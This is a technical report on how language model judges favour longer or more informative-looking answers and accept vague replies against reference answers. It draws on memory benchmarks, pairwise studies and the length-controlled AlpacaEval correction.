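# Length and vagueness bias in language model judges

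## How a language model judge marks an answer

A language model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to mark the answers of other language models. It reads a question, one or more answers, and a judge prompt that sets out what counts as correct or better, then returns a mark or a preference. Judges are cheap and fast, and they can mark free-form answers that no answer key could list in advance. Many benchmark scores are now counts of judges' marks, so any systematic error in a judge's marking carries over into the score.

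This report covers two such errors. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers when quality is equal. The other error is accepting a vague answer, one that is on the right topic but leaves out the specific detail the question asks for. Judges can make this error when they mark against a reference answer (or gold answer), the answer that a benchmark treats as correct. It matters most in tests of memory, where the whole task is to recall the detail.

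### Why judges replaced word-overlap scores

Question-answering benchmarks used to rely on two automatic scores. Exact match gives a point only when the answer and the reference are the same string. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

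F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Token F1 equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Scorers usually ignore capitals, punctuation and articles, and many papers report the result on a scale of 0 to 100.

A correct answer can do badly on both scores if its wording differs from the reference answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Look and What to Use*, give the question "How many doctor's appointments did I go to in March?", with the reference answer "2". Their system, MemLoc, replied in a full sentence that there were two doctors and named them. The count is right, but they report a token F1 of 7.7. The standard formula gives 0 if the scorer treats "Two" and "2" as different words, and 15 to 18 if it treats them as the same, so the reply does badly either way. Wang and colleagues attribute the question to LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations,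 but it comes from another benchmark, LongMemEval, and appears under that benchmark in the published results of Hindsight, another memory system. The example also shows that token F1 has a length bias, opposite to the judges', because every extra word lowers precision even if what it adds is true.

In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) marked by hand 1,288 answers from eight models to 161 reading-comprehension questions, then correlated their marks with each automatic score. The correlation was 0.22 for exact match. For token F1 it was 0.40 when a score of 0.5 counted as a pass, and no higher than 0.45 at any other threshold they tried. Three language model judges averaged 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. Exact match failed every answer from one of the eight models, often because the model wrote something like "93.5%" where the reference had "93.5". The judges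 did well on numbers and dates and less well on job titles.

Word overlap can still be useful for comparing whole systems. In *CUS-QA* (2025), older overlap measures correlated above 0.85 with human marks when comparing systems on text questions, probably because so many of the answers were names. Judges did better than overlap on single answers. Judges are not always lenient. In *ListQA* (2026), where models had to produce lists of facts, a judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 list items and was slightly stricter than they were.

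The choice of score can reverse a ranking. *ERSkill* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for several systems on LoCoMo. A-Mem, a memory system, got a token F1 of 32.96 and a judge score of 43.63. GEPA, a method that draws lessons from past attempts, got a token F1 of 10.35 and a judge score of 57.00. We can't tell from these two scores alone whether GEPA gave correct answers in long sentences, which lowers token F1, whether the judge passed some answers that lacked the fact, or both.

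### The two forms of judging

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the set of answers to evaluate, C is the context (instructions, criteria and any worked examples) and R is the verdict. The judge compares the answers if X contains two, and gives an absolute mark if it contains only one.

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge receives two answers to one question and returns "first", "second" or, in many set-ups, "tie". It usually has no reference answer, so it must decide which answer is better on its own, and features that merely tend to go with quality, such as length, can sway it. The order of the answers can also sway it, an error researchers call position bias. The verdict is purely relative, so an answer can win even when both are wrong.

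Some of the agreement between judges and people on such verdicts comes from chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with three possible verdicts, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges' raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than their kappa.

In **reference-based grading**, the judge sees one answer and marks it correct or wrong. The context C includes the reference answer. MemLoc's judge prompt, for instance, contains the question, the reference and the answer, and the judge must reply yes or no. Position bias between answers cannot arise with only one answer to grade. The judge also doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself, because it only has to check whether the answer matches the reference.

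That makes the task easier, but it also limits what the judge can detect. In the doctor's-appointments example, MemLoc's reply named a dentist called Tom and a dermatologist called Mike. In the same conversation history, Hindsight found appointments with Dr Smith, a primary care physician, and Dr Thompson, an orthopaedic surgeon. A judge given only the reference answer "2" cannot detect the invented names, and it will mark the reply correct because the number is right.

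A reference-based judge can go wrong in two ways, and each has its own rate:

- The **false acceptance rate** is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct.
- The **false rejection rate** is the share of correct answers that the judge marks wrong.

The false rejection rate is measured over correct answers, and the false acceptance rate over wrong ones. Suppose a system gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 78 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is 2 in 80, or 2.5%, and its false acceptance rate is 8 in 20, or 40%. Yet it marks 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The better the system, the fewer wrong answers it gives, and the less a high false acceptance rate lowers the judge's overall accuracy.

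### What memory benchmarks ask for

A memory-augmented system is a language model with a store of past interactions. It first stores whole sessions, single exchanges, or short facts and summaries that a model extracts from conversations. When a question comes in, it searches the store and retrieves the few entries that seem most relevant. The language model then writes an answer from those entries. A detail can be lost at any of these steps. A summary might mention a holiday but omit what the user bought there, or the search might retrieve a different conversation about the same place. The model then has the topic but not the fact, which can easily lead to a vague answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *LongMemEval* that compressing conversations into separate facts about the user lowered accuracy overall, because information was lost.

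LoCoMo, which Maharana et al. (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, introduced, tests recall of long conversations between two speakers. A conversation averages about 600 turns and runs over as many as 32 sessions. The question set that memory researchers use covers ten conversations and has 1,986 questions, of which most published scores use 1,540, as *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) does. *AMA* (2026) breaks these down:

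| Question type | What it requires | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | one stored fact | 841 |
| Temporal | when something happened, or in what order | 321 |
| Multi-hop | facts from several places in the conversation | 282 |
| Open-domain | the conversation plus general knowledge | 96 |

The 446 questions left out are adversarial ones that the conversation gives no way to answer. The right response is to abstain by saying that the system does not know or has no record. *SAGE* (2026) leaves them out because they test abstention and have no reference answers. As a result, abstaining never earns a point on the usual 1,540 questions. A system that has lost the fact therefore loses no points by giving a vague answer, which the judge might mark correct.

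LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's earlier chats with an assistant. They cover five abilities: extracting a piece of information, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with facts that change, and abstaining. Thirty questions rest on a false premise, and there the correct reply is an abstention. In the shorter standard version each question comes with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and in the longer version with about 1.5 million. Wu and colleagues hid the facts on purpose. A user who has bought a car might never announce it, and might only ask for help with car insurance. The reference is usually a short phrase, though open-ended questions have a written description of a good answer instead. Since correct answers can take many forms, Wu and colleagues rejected exact matching and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model,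 as the judge. They report more than 97% agreement with human experts. (A successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), is a different test, with 451 questions about the histories of web-browsing agents.)

### Six replies about a trip to Hawaii

Chen and colleagues print a LoCoMo judge prompt with a sample question about what the user got on the last trip to Hawaii. The reference answer is a shell necklace. Here are six replies that a memory system might give, with the token F1 of each and the mark it deserves in a test of recall.

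| Kind of reply | Reply | Token F1 | Deserved mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "A shell necklace." | 100 | correct |
| Long and correct | "The last time you went to Hawaii, you came back with a necklace made of shells." | 12.5 | correct |
| Coarse but true | "A souvenir." | 0 | wrong |
| Non-committal | "Hawaii is such a special place, and what people bring home from there can mean a lot." | 0 | wrong |
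| Specific and wrong | "A shell bracelet." | 50 | wrong |
| Abstention | "I have no record of that." | 0 | wrong |

Token F1 mistakenly gives the bracelet reply four times the score of the long correct reply, though it gives both vague replies zero. A language model judge should easily correct that mistake, but it may pass vague replies that token F1 would reject.

A vague answer is an on-topic answer that is either coarse or non-committal. The coarse reply, "you got a souvenir", follows from "you got a shell necklace", at least on the ordinary understanding that a necklace brought home from a holiday is a souvenir. The reverse doesn't follow, since a souvenir could also be a mug. The coarse reply is therefore true but leaves open which souvenir the user got, so it doesn't answer the question. The non-committal reply contains no claim about what this user got, so nobody could check it against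 the conversation and find it true or false.

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) lists the correct answers to a question from finest to coarsest. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. A separate score for informativeness, exp(−λ(i − 1)), is 1 for the finest level (i = 1) and falls with each coarser level, at a rate set by λ. The paper also identifies trivial answers, which anyone could give after seeing the question with the name blanked out, such as "Earth" when asked where somebody was born.

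"A souvenir" is nearly trivial in this sense, because it fits a trip to anywhere and a system with an empty store could produce it. "Some jewellery" is also coarse, but a system would probably need some trace of the conversation to produce it.

Yona and colleagues would give the coarse answer some credit, which is reasonable because they want to measure how much a model knows, and a model that can only place a birth in Essex does know something. *Granuscore* (2026) points out that people also choose their level of detail deliberately, trading precision against the risk of being wrong. A memory test has the narrower purpose of checking whether the system kept a particular fact, and the answer "a souvenir" is no evidence that it did.

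Several other things look like vagueness, and a judge has to treat them differently.

*Paraphrase.* "A necklace made of shells" implies the reference answer and the reference answer implies it. It deserves full marks.

Length and vagueness vary independently, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. "Shell necklace" is a complete answer in two words, while the non-committal reply uses seventeen words and gives no information.

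The hedged answer "I think it was a shell necklace" still names the fact, only with less confidence. "A shell necklace, or maybe a mug" is coarse by the definition above, even though it contains the right words, because the reference answer implies it but it doesn't imply the reference answer.

An abstention such as "I have no record of that" also leaves out the fact, but the user can see that it is missing and look elsewhere. A vague reply makes the omission harder to notice.

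The one-way test needs an extra condition to handle partial answers. Suppose the reference is "a shell necklace and a ukulele" and the reply is "a shell necklace". The reference implies the reply, but the reply doesn't imply the reference, so the test alone would class the reply as vague even though it fully states one of the two required facts. The fix is to split the reference into its separate facts and call a reply vague only if it states none of them.

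Some answers are still hard to mark. "A necklace" is coarse by the definition, yet many people would accept it as an answer to the Hawaii question. A benchmark's designers have to decide how much detail the question requires, including whether an answer must mention the shells, before any judge can mark such answers consistently.

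## How strongly judges prefer longer answers

Length bias is easiest to see in pairwise comparison, where researchers have measured it since 2023, mostly on open-ended chat questions. Their results differ a good deal, partly because judges differ and partly because the researchers measured different things and called them all length bias.

### The first measurements

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 answers to MT-Bench questions that contained a numbered list, asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list in which half the items restated the other half. A judge failed if it called the padded answer better than the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21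 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three judges correctly declared a tie when they compared two identical answers.

There is little doubt about the right verdict in this test, because repeating every point in a list doesn't make the list better. But the test is small, and two failures in 23 are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. It is also narrow, because doubling a list is a crude kind of padding that a capable judge can recognise as repetition.

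In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a small open model write 100 answers to each of three creative writing prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a draw unless the two verdicts matched. Longer answers tended to win, and nearly always won when the difference in word count was large.

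The longer blog posts may have been better, as Saito and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore turned to HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer response, but much less often with those who had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues measure this bias as how often the judge disagreed with people who preferred the shorter response, minus how often it disagreed with people who preferred the longer one. The difference was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. So GPT-4 was substantially biased despite nearly passing the padding test, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was much smaller than that test suggested.

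### Longer answers usually contain more

People also tend to choose longer answers, in HH-RLHF and elsewhere, often for good reason, as when a longer travel guide covers more places. A judge that picks the longer answer may also be responding to its content. The judge's preference is a bias only to the extent that it would persist if the two answers were equally good.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two influences. They start from the win rate of a model m against a baseline model b:

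WinRate(m, b) = E_x [ 1{ Q_e(z_m | x) > Q_e(z_b | x) } ]

Here z_m and z_b are the two models' answers to an instruction x, and Q_e is the quality of an answer as the judge e sees it. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge rates m's answer higher. Hu and colleagues then assume that Q_e depends on two things:

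- **Desirability**, D_e(z | x), is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It covers matters such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and does not depend on length.
- **Information mass**, H_e(z | x), is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length.

Information mass is estimated as a conditional entropy, H(Z | X) = H(X, Z) − H(X), which is the entropy of the instruction X and answer Z together minus the entropy of the instruction alone. Each entropy has the form −tr(Σ log Σ), where Σ is a normalised covariance matrix of the vectors representing the texts. The entropy is larger when the vectors spread over more directions. Repeating the same text makes an answer longer without increasing its information mass.

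Hu and colleagues give no formula for how desirability and information mass combine, so their decomposition is a hypothesis about what influences a judge's preference. They tested it on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, using a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as both the baseline model and the judge.

One experiment held information mass nearly constant, to within 0.005 on the paper's scale, and varied desirability. GPT-4 wrote answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic, and each kind lost to its ordinary answers more often than it won. So did answers full of broad, unrelated detail, and answers made three times as long by repeating the ordinary answer. Answers written to be especially logical won more than half the time.

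In the other experiment, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers without constraining desirability. The concise answers averaged 112 words, the ordinary ones 373 and the detailed ones 488. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons against the ordinary ones, and the detailed answers won 65.8%. They conclude that length affects the verdict mainly by adding information. That conclusion depends on the detailed answers being no better in other respects, which is hard to guarantee because asking for detail could also produce a more careful answer.

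Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 people who work in the technology industry to judge the same comparisons. The concise answers won only 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%. People chose the concise answers less often than GPT-4 did, and the detailed ones nearly as often, so they shared most of GPT-4's preference for detail in this experiment. People and GPT-4 can still disagree on individual questions. When the instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words to a much shorter one that people liked better.

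Hu and colleagues also compared answers of roughly equal length. They had GPT-4 write five baseline answers to every instruction, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compared each answer with the baseline from its own band. (Length-controlled win rates instead correct for length statistically after the judging.) The detailed answers' win rate fell from 65.8% to 55.4%, which removed about two-thirds of their lead over 50%. The concise answers' win rate rose from 16.0% to 28.4%. They still lost most comparisons, perhaps partly because the bands are wide. The baselines in the shortest band averaged 146 words, a third more than the concise answers. Human judges' win rates on the matched pairs were within about one percentage point of GPT-4's.

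The same baselines show that GPT-4's preference for longer answers has a limit. Hu and colleagues compared each band with GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words in this comparison.

| Average length of the answers | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

Longer answers can also make a new version of a model look more improved than it is. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the smallest model, the training lengthened the average answer from 204 to 283 words. Its win rate rose by 4.7 points against the usual baseline, but by only 3.2 points against baseline answers of similar length. For the largest model, the gains were 8.3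 and 7.0 points.

Both groups suspect that the preference comes from training on human choices. Hu and colleagues examined 14 preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also ran ten reward models, which developers train on such data to score answers. All ten gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise ones the lowest. A language model trained on these scores could easily learn the same preference and then apply it as a judge. The direct test would be to train a judge on preferences balanced for length and see whether the bias goes away.

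### Padding that adds no facts

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, returned to padding in a less obvious form than a doubled list. For 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version that was meant to elaborate without adding new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Soumik treats a tie as the right verdict for every pair and scores the bias as

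b = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer)

The score is +1 for a judge that always chooses the longer answer, −1 for one that always chooses the shorter, and 0 for one with no preference.

A judge could get a score near 0 by ignoring how much an answer contains. To rule this out, Soumik added 25 pairs in which the longer answer is better. The longer answers are thorough and average 485 words. Each shorter answer is a copy of the longer one, cut off at the end of a sentence after about 40% of its length. A judge that ignores both length and content would choose correctly about half the time.

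The table gives the results for five judges. The middle column comes from a judge prompt that requires step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt | Share of cut-off pairs judged correctly, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
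| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

All five judges detected missing content, but they differed on the padded pairs. Soumik concludes that the Llama and Gemini models favour length, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o respond more to quality.

That contrast is less certain than it looks. With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one. Unless it called nearly all the other pairs ties, a lead of six could easily be chance. The scores of +0.40 and +0.44 mean leads of 20 and 22 pairs for the longer answer, which chance would rarely produce even if the judge never called a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also moved towards longer answers under the step-by-step prompt, with GPT-4o's score rising by 0.30. A judge's length bias therefore depends on its prompt as well as on the model, and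 asking for more careful reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce it.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test, a judge that preferred the longer answer was choosing the original rather than added filler. Some of the expansions may also have been clearer, so a judge could reasonably prefer them even though they added no new facts.

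Formatting had a larger effect than length for four of the judges. When only the layout differed, they preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same kind of scale, though Llama's +0.40 is slightly below its own padding score. GPT-4o scored +0.10. Long answers often have more headings and lists than short ones, so if a comparison doesn't control for formatting, some of the measured length effect may come from formatting.

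### Judges compared with people

Another way to decide whether a judge favours longer answers too much is to compare it with people. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,205 pairs of answers to 243 instructions in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve model judges then compared the same pairs in both orders. Mikhailov and colleagues measure length bias as the judge's rate of favouring the longer answer minus the annotators' rate on the same pairs, adjusted for ties.

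Judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons on average, and people in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured it more often than people did. The gap was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 11.3 percentage points, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 9.9. It was 6.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The judges' excess depends on how much the two answers differ in length. On overall quality, it was practically zero (−0.2 points) when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Pairs of similar length therefore lower the average excess.

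The pairs that human annotators called ties come closest to a test with quality held equal. When the annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A judge with no length preference would choose it about half the time. These figures exclude pairs that the judge also called ties, so the judge chose the longer answer in a smaller share of all human ties. Only one annotator labelled each pair, with a later review, so the judge may have noticed a real difference in quality in some of these pairs.

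The results for separate criteria are harder to explain by content. The excess was largest for naturalness, at 6.5 points, and was 6.2 points for both truthfulness and safety, but only 1.4 for relevance. A longer answer could be more relevant because it covers more of the request, but length does not make an answer truer or safer, and each added sentence could introduce a mistake. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content vary together in their pairs, so the excess does not isolate the effect of length.

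### Informativeness bias

If judges prefer longer answers mainly because length suggests more information, they should also prefer the more informative-looking of two equally long answers. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this on judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question is "What is the name of the park in this photograph?" One answer points out that the image doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly said that the name couldn't be determined.

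Zou and colleagues define informativeness as how richly an answer goes beyond a minimal reply, through explanations, facts, context or examples. They had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image and under instructions to ignore correctness. They then divided the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative or the less informative answer, and compared the judge's accuracy on the two sets:

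Informativeness bias = accuracy when people prefer the more informative answer − accuracy when people prefer the less informative answer

On the benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer and on 26.3% of the other pairs. The gap between these rates, 59.0 points, is the bias. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the bias was leading the judge to the wrong answer on those other pairs.

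They measure length bias in the same way, dividing the pairs by length:

Length bias = accuracy when people prefer the longer answer − accuracy when people prefer the shorter answer

This came to 32.9 points for GPT-4o. Most of the informativeness bias remained when Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length. It fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

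One reason seems to be that the judges barely used the image. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it. A judge that doesn't check the facts has only the text to go on, and a detailed text looks better than a sparse one. GPT-4o both supplied the informativeness labels and served as a judge, which could exaggerate its own score but can't account for the large biases of the other models.

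Zou and colleagues call informativeness the root cause of length bias. Their length-matched test shows that informativeness has its own effect, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of length. Testing for that would require pairs that are equally informative but differ in length. Soumik's padded pairs come close, and the Llama and Gemini judges still favoured the longer answer. However, an expansion that elaborates and gives examples counts as more informative under Zou and colleagues' definition, even if it adds no facts. The results are consistent with each other if judges reward the appearance of extra information. Plain repetition doesn't create that appearance, which would explain why GPT-4 rejected the answers that Hu and colleagues pasted three times.

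GPT-4o's length bias fell from 32.9 to 16.9 points when it first answered the question itself and used its answer as a reference. Its accuracy also fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.1%, because it rejected correct details that its own answer omitted. Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, avoids this problem by having the judge correct both answers against the image and merge them into one reference before comparing the answers. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy was 75.8% and its length bias 20.3 points, but its informativeness bias remained large, at 44.8 points.

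### How the definitions disagree

Three of these measures give a signed number for length bias: the padding score (Soumik), the excess over people (Mikhailov and colleagues) and the accuracy gap (Zou and colleagues). Saito and colleagues' measure is the accuracy gap in another form. Write A_L for the judge's accuracy when people prefer the longer answer and A_S for its accuracy when they prefer the shorter. If there are no ties, an error rate is 1 minus an accuracy, and the difference in error rates that Saito and colleagues compute is

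(1 − A_S) − (1 − A_L) = A_L − A_S

which is the accuracy gap. The excess over people is a different quantity. If people prefer the longer answer in a share p of the pairs, then, again without ties,

excess = (1 − p)(1 − A_S) − p(1 − A_L)

The first term counts the pairs where the judge wrongly chose the longer answer, and the second counts those where it wrongly chose the shorter. The two kinds of error can cancel out.

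Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 80 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 20. A judge disagrees with them on 8 pairs in each group. Its accuracy is 72 of 80, or 90%, when people prefer the longer answer, and 12 of 20, or 60%, when they prefer the shorter. But it chooses the longer answer in 72 + 8 = 80 pairs, as often as people do. Suppose the same judge also sees 50 padded pairs. It chooses the longer answer in 9, chooses the shorter in 15, and declares a tie in 26.

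| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 90% − 60% | +30 points |
| Excess over people | 80% − 80% | 0 points |
| Padding score | 9/50 − 15/50 | −0.12 |

The same judge thus has a strong length bias by the accuracy gap, no length bias by the excess, and a slight bias towards brevity by the padding score. The accuracy gap shows that a good short answer is much more likely to lose unfairly than a good long one. The excess shows that, over the whole set, the judge doesn't pick long answers more often than people would. The padding score shows how the judge treats filler, which may be rare in the other 100 pairs.

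Each measure can also mislead. Random errors lower the excess when people mostly prefer the longer answer. In the example, a judge that chose at random would pick the longer answer in half the pairs and get an excess of −30 points, despite having no preference for shorter answers. This may explain some of the negative results in *PRIMEAPE*. The only two judges with a negative average, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were among the three that most often failed to return a usable verdict and agreed least with people. In Hindi, where people preferred the longer answer in 77.0% of comparisons, the average excess was −2.8 points. Excluding those three judges raised the Hindi average to +0.4 points and the average over all languages from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

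The accuracy gap can also overstate a judge's bias. A short answer often beats a long one because the long one contains a mistake, and finding a mistake is harder than noticing that something is missing. A judge unaffected by length would then do worse on the pairs where people prefer the shorter answer, and would appear biased. Saito and colleagues add that their measure ignores how much longer the longer answer is, so they also recommend plotting agreement against the difference in length.

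For a benchmark testing whether judges treat concise answers fairly, the most useful single figure is probably a judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is the right choice. The labels for these pairs must be reliable. They are reliable by construction when the longer answer is a padded copy of the shorter one, but only approximately reliable when they come from human preferences.

### Which judges and tasks show the bias now

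Llama 3.3 70B shows the clearest preference for longer answers, with the highest padding score in Soumik's test and the second-largest excess over people's preference in *PRIMEAPE*. Results for the other judges in both tests conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured padded answers in Soumik's test but exceeded people's preference for longer answers by only 2.8 points in *PRIMEAPE*. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer in Soumik's test but exceeded people's preference by 6.6 points in *PRIMEAPE*. One test is not enough to conclude that either judge is free of length bias.

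GPT-5 is the newest judge in any of these studies. Its excess averaged 3.7 points but ranged from −4.4 in English to +12.4 in Spanish, so a check in English alone would have missed the excess. Mikhailov and colleagues used newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, to help prepare their paper, but did not test them as judges. GPT-4 handled doubled lists better than GPT-3.5 did, which is some reason to expect newer models to resist crude padding, but much less reason to expect them to resist an answer that looks more informative.

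The bias appears most reliably in open-ended tasks such as creative writing and general chat, especially when one answer is at least twice as long as the other. It also appears in questions about images, where there are facts to check, because judges often fail to check them. It can reverse in summarisation. Huang et al. (2023), cited by Saito and colleagues, found that GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries for faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it graded each summary on its own.

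Memory benchmarks instead grade replies against a reference answer, and none of these studies measures length bias in that setting. A judge given the reference "a shell necklace" has less need to use length as a sign of quality, but a long reply still contains more text that might seem to match.

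## Removing the effect of length from comparisons

A benchmark can correct for length after the judge has given its verdicts, or it can try to keep length from affecting the verdicts. Correcting afterwards takes less work because it needs no new answers or verdicts.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the main statistical correction. AlpacaEval's raw win rate is the average probability that the judge assigns to a model's answer being better than the baseline's. The correction estimates what that win rate would have been if the two models' answers had been equally long.

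They first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction x:

P(m beats b) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the model, b is the baseline, and logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. The sum inside has three terms:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
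- **Length:** Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so going from 500 extra words to 600 matters less than going from none to 100.
- **Instruction:** γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much the model's chances depend on that difficulty.

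They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

Corrected win rate = 100 · E_x [ logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

The result is still 50% when a model is compared with itself, and swapping the model and the baseline still turns a score of w into 100 − w, as with an ordinary win rate. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties γ_x once, from all the models together, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the other scores.

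Suppose a wordy model has a length coefficient φ of 1 and a general advantage of −0.4, meaning it is somewhat worse than the baseline. The table shows the calculation for four invented instructions.

| Δ / s | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win probability | With length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.3 | 70.4% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.3 | 51.5% | 33.2% |
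| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| **Average** | | | **55.2%** | **40.2%** |

If the regression fits well, the raw win rate is about 55%, so the model appears to beat the baseline. Correcting for length lowers the win rate to 40%. The correction has no effect on the last instruction because the two answers were already the same length.

To see how easily developers could game the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues gave several models two prompts, one asking them to be as brief as possible without leaving out necessary information and the other asking for as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates under both prompts and the gap between them in points.

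| Model | Raw: brief to detailed | Raw gap | Corrected: brief to detailed | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% to 22.0% | 6.2 |
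| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 0.9 | 4.5% to 6.8% | 2.3 |

For the baseline model, the gap between the brief and detailed prompts fell from 41.4 points to 9.7, and for Mixtral it almost vanished. The correction helped the other models less. Claude 2.1's gap fell from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. These models have higher win rates after correction, so most of their gaps still shrank relative to their win rates. Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the average, fell from 25% to 10%. A developer could still raise Claude 2.1's corrected score from 25.3% under the ordinary prompt to 30.3% by asking it for more detail.

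The correction can change rankings considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's, and the correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model that Snorkel had tuned on preference data wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The gap between the two models shrank from 19.1 points to 0.2.

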